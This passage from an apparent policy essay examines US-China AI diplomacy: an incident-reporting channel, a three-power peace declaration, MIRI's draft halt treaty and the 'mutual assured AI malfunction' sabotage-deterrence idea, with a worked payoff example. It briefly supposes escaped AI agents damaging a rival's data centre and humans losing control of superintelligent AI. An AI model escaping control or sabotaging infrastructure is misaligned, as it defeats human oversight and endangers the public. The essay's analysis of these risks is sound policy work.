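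An AI channel also faces a problem the hotline did not, because a government usually knows when it has launched its own aircraft but may not know what a private company's AI agents are doing. In July, OpenAI did not come forward until five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Each government would need a law requiring developers to report serious incidents to it within hours.

The G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December is the two presidents' next chance to settle some of this. Trump says that Xi will come, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists new technologies among the summit's main themes. But when they meet, the presidents also have to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

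Political conditions are also getting worse. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, which the economist Guo Shan told CNA makes it harder for him to deliver what he promises. She also thought that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had reduced the chance of AI safety talks. If Beijing doubts that American promises will last, it has less reason to make concessions in return.

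### The three-power declaration

On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they also held a summit there with Vladimir Putin. The Russian president said that the three countries "hold joint responsibility for maintaining international peace", according to Daily Sabah. Their joint statement has four points, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full:

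1. They committed to reform the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. They said that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, and said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

None of the points mentions AI. The White House also published the statement, with the United States named first, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). All three governments clearly support the text, while their support for the guardrails is less clear. But the declaration contains no deadlines, no division of the work and no way to check progress. Reuters reported that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The three governments therefore claim joint responsibility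 without accepting any duty that they could be said to have broken.

The fourth point repeated a statement about nuclear war that the three had made with Britain and France in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. China still rejects three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals, because it has a little over 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each.

The three countries also cannot do some of what they announced. Two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify an amendment to the UN Charter, so either Britain or France could block it. None of the three belongs to the International Criminal Court, which has about 120 member states and has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest.

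Ukraine took no part in the summit, although the three leaders discussed the war there. Germany, France, Britain, Japan and South Korea were also absent, and European allies held their own meeting in Berlin that day. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, summed up the usual complaint: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Any AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would face the same complaint, which would be harder to answer if the agreement bound other countries while requiring little of the United States and China.

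### A halt led by two countries

Two much stronger proposals start from the danger that someone will soon build AI far more capable than humans. One is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose limits and inspections came up earlier. The other is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It describes a world in which countries hold back from building such AI because their rivals would otherwise sabotage their projects.

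| | MIRI draft treaty | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The United States and China first, then any state that joins | Any state able to sabotage a rival's project |
| Who decides | Both leading states together, though inspectors from either can refuse a large training run | Each state alone |
| What is forbidden | Training and research beyond set limits | Any project that rivals think would let one state dominate |
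| Enforcement | Sanctions first, with sabotage or military attack as a last resort | Cyberattacks first, with strikes on data centres as a last resort |

MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how to control such a system, so whoever builds it first would lose along with everyone else. If both governments believed this, neither would want to win the race, and the treaty would mainly reassure each that the other had stopped. It would also commit them to restrain their own companies and keep other countries from continuing alone.

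An agreement on AI between rival states depends on how seriously both governments take the risk, because one that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or recoverable may still prefer to race. Since both must consent to a treaty, it can be only as strict as the less worried government will accept, which follows Underdal's argument that the least enthusiastic party determines what can be agreed.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government currently seems worried enough to agree to a halt. Trump has said that Washington will not permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential" of AI, and Xi's call for human control is not a call to stop. A halt has some support in Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on superintelligence, but one member's statement is little evidence of how a majority would vote.

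Other objections would remain even if both presidents changed their minds. Countries would give up medicines and other benefits that more capable AI might bring. They would have to restrict research and question scientists, which a democracy would find hard to defend and an authoritarian government could abuse. The halt is meant to last until development is safe, and somebody would have to decide when that is. If both countries had to agree, either could prolong the halt indefinitely, perhaps because it was behind. If the halt instead expired unless both renewed it, the rule would favour whichever country was keener to race.

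The draft would give China the same vote as the United States and let it keep its veto over the council. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to submit to a majority that the United States controlled. The draft therefore removes one of the main Soviet objections of 1946, but not the fear of what inspectors might learn.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that, even without a signed agreement, the threat of sabotage would keep any country from trying to build AI that would let it dominate the others. If a country came close, they expect its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would otherwise face either domination or an accident that harmed everyone. They call this form of deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' situation.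 To make it more stable, they suggest that countries make clear which actions would lead to which responses, and build large data centres far from cities.

An example with invented numbers shows when such threats would work. Suppose success is worth 10 to the country that tries, and either kind of sabotage would end the project. A cyberattack would waste 1, while bombing the data centres would destroy 10. If $p$ is the chance that sabotage succeeds and $L$ is the loss it causes, the country will hold back when

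$$(1-p)\times 10 < pL, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{10}{10+L}.$$

The threat of bombing deters a country if the bombing would succeed more than half the time, whereas a threatened cyberattack would have to succeed more than 91% of the time.

The rival may be willing to carry out a weaker threat but not a stronger one, because the stronger one is more likely to start a war. Suppose the rival would lose 10 if the project succeeded and 100 in a war. If bombing carried a 20% risk of war, the expected loss from war would be 20, so the rival would not bomb even a project that was certain to succeed. If a cyberattack carried a 1% risk, the expected loss would be only 1, so the rival would attack any project with more than a 10% chance of success.

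Hendrycks and his co-authors would say the rival stands to lose far more than 10. If it stood to lose 50, it would bomb once it thought the project had more than a 40% chance of success. The threat would then be credible, but a mistaken estimate could start a war.

Such mistakes are likely, because the rival has to act before the project has harmed anyone. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, made a related criticism in 2025. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a country acting against a secret AI project has to judge how advanced the project is and how dangerous it will be. Supporters reply that spies can follow the largest projects, because these use enormous data centres and employ many people. That is true with today's methods, but better methods could make a dangerous project much smaller.

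AI accidents could also be mistaken for attacks. A country might suspect sabotage when a software fault had caused its training run to fail. If escaped AI agents damaged a rival's data centre, the rival might think a government had sent them. The incident channel would help in both cases, especially for countries that threaten each other's data centres.

Iran's nuclear programme offers some evidence of what sabotage can do. A computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and expanded the programme. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, they did much more damage, but inspectors lost access to the uranium. Sabotage delayed the programme but did not end it, although a delay might be worth more in an AI race that lasts only a few years.

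Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, returned to the subject in an essay on 22 November 2026. According to VOA, he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people. If he is right, deterring a single country's bid for dominance is not enough, because several countries advancing cautiously at the same speed could all build such an AI. Threats of sabotage might stop any one country from pulling ahead, but the countries would still need to agree on where to stop.
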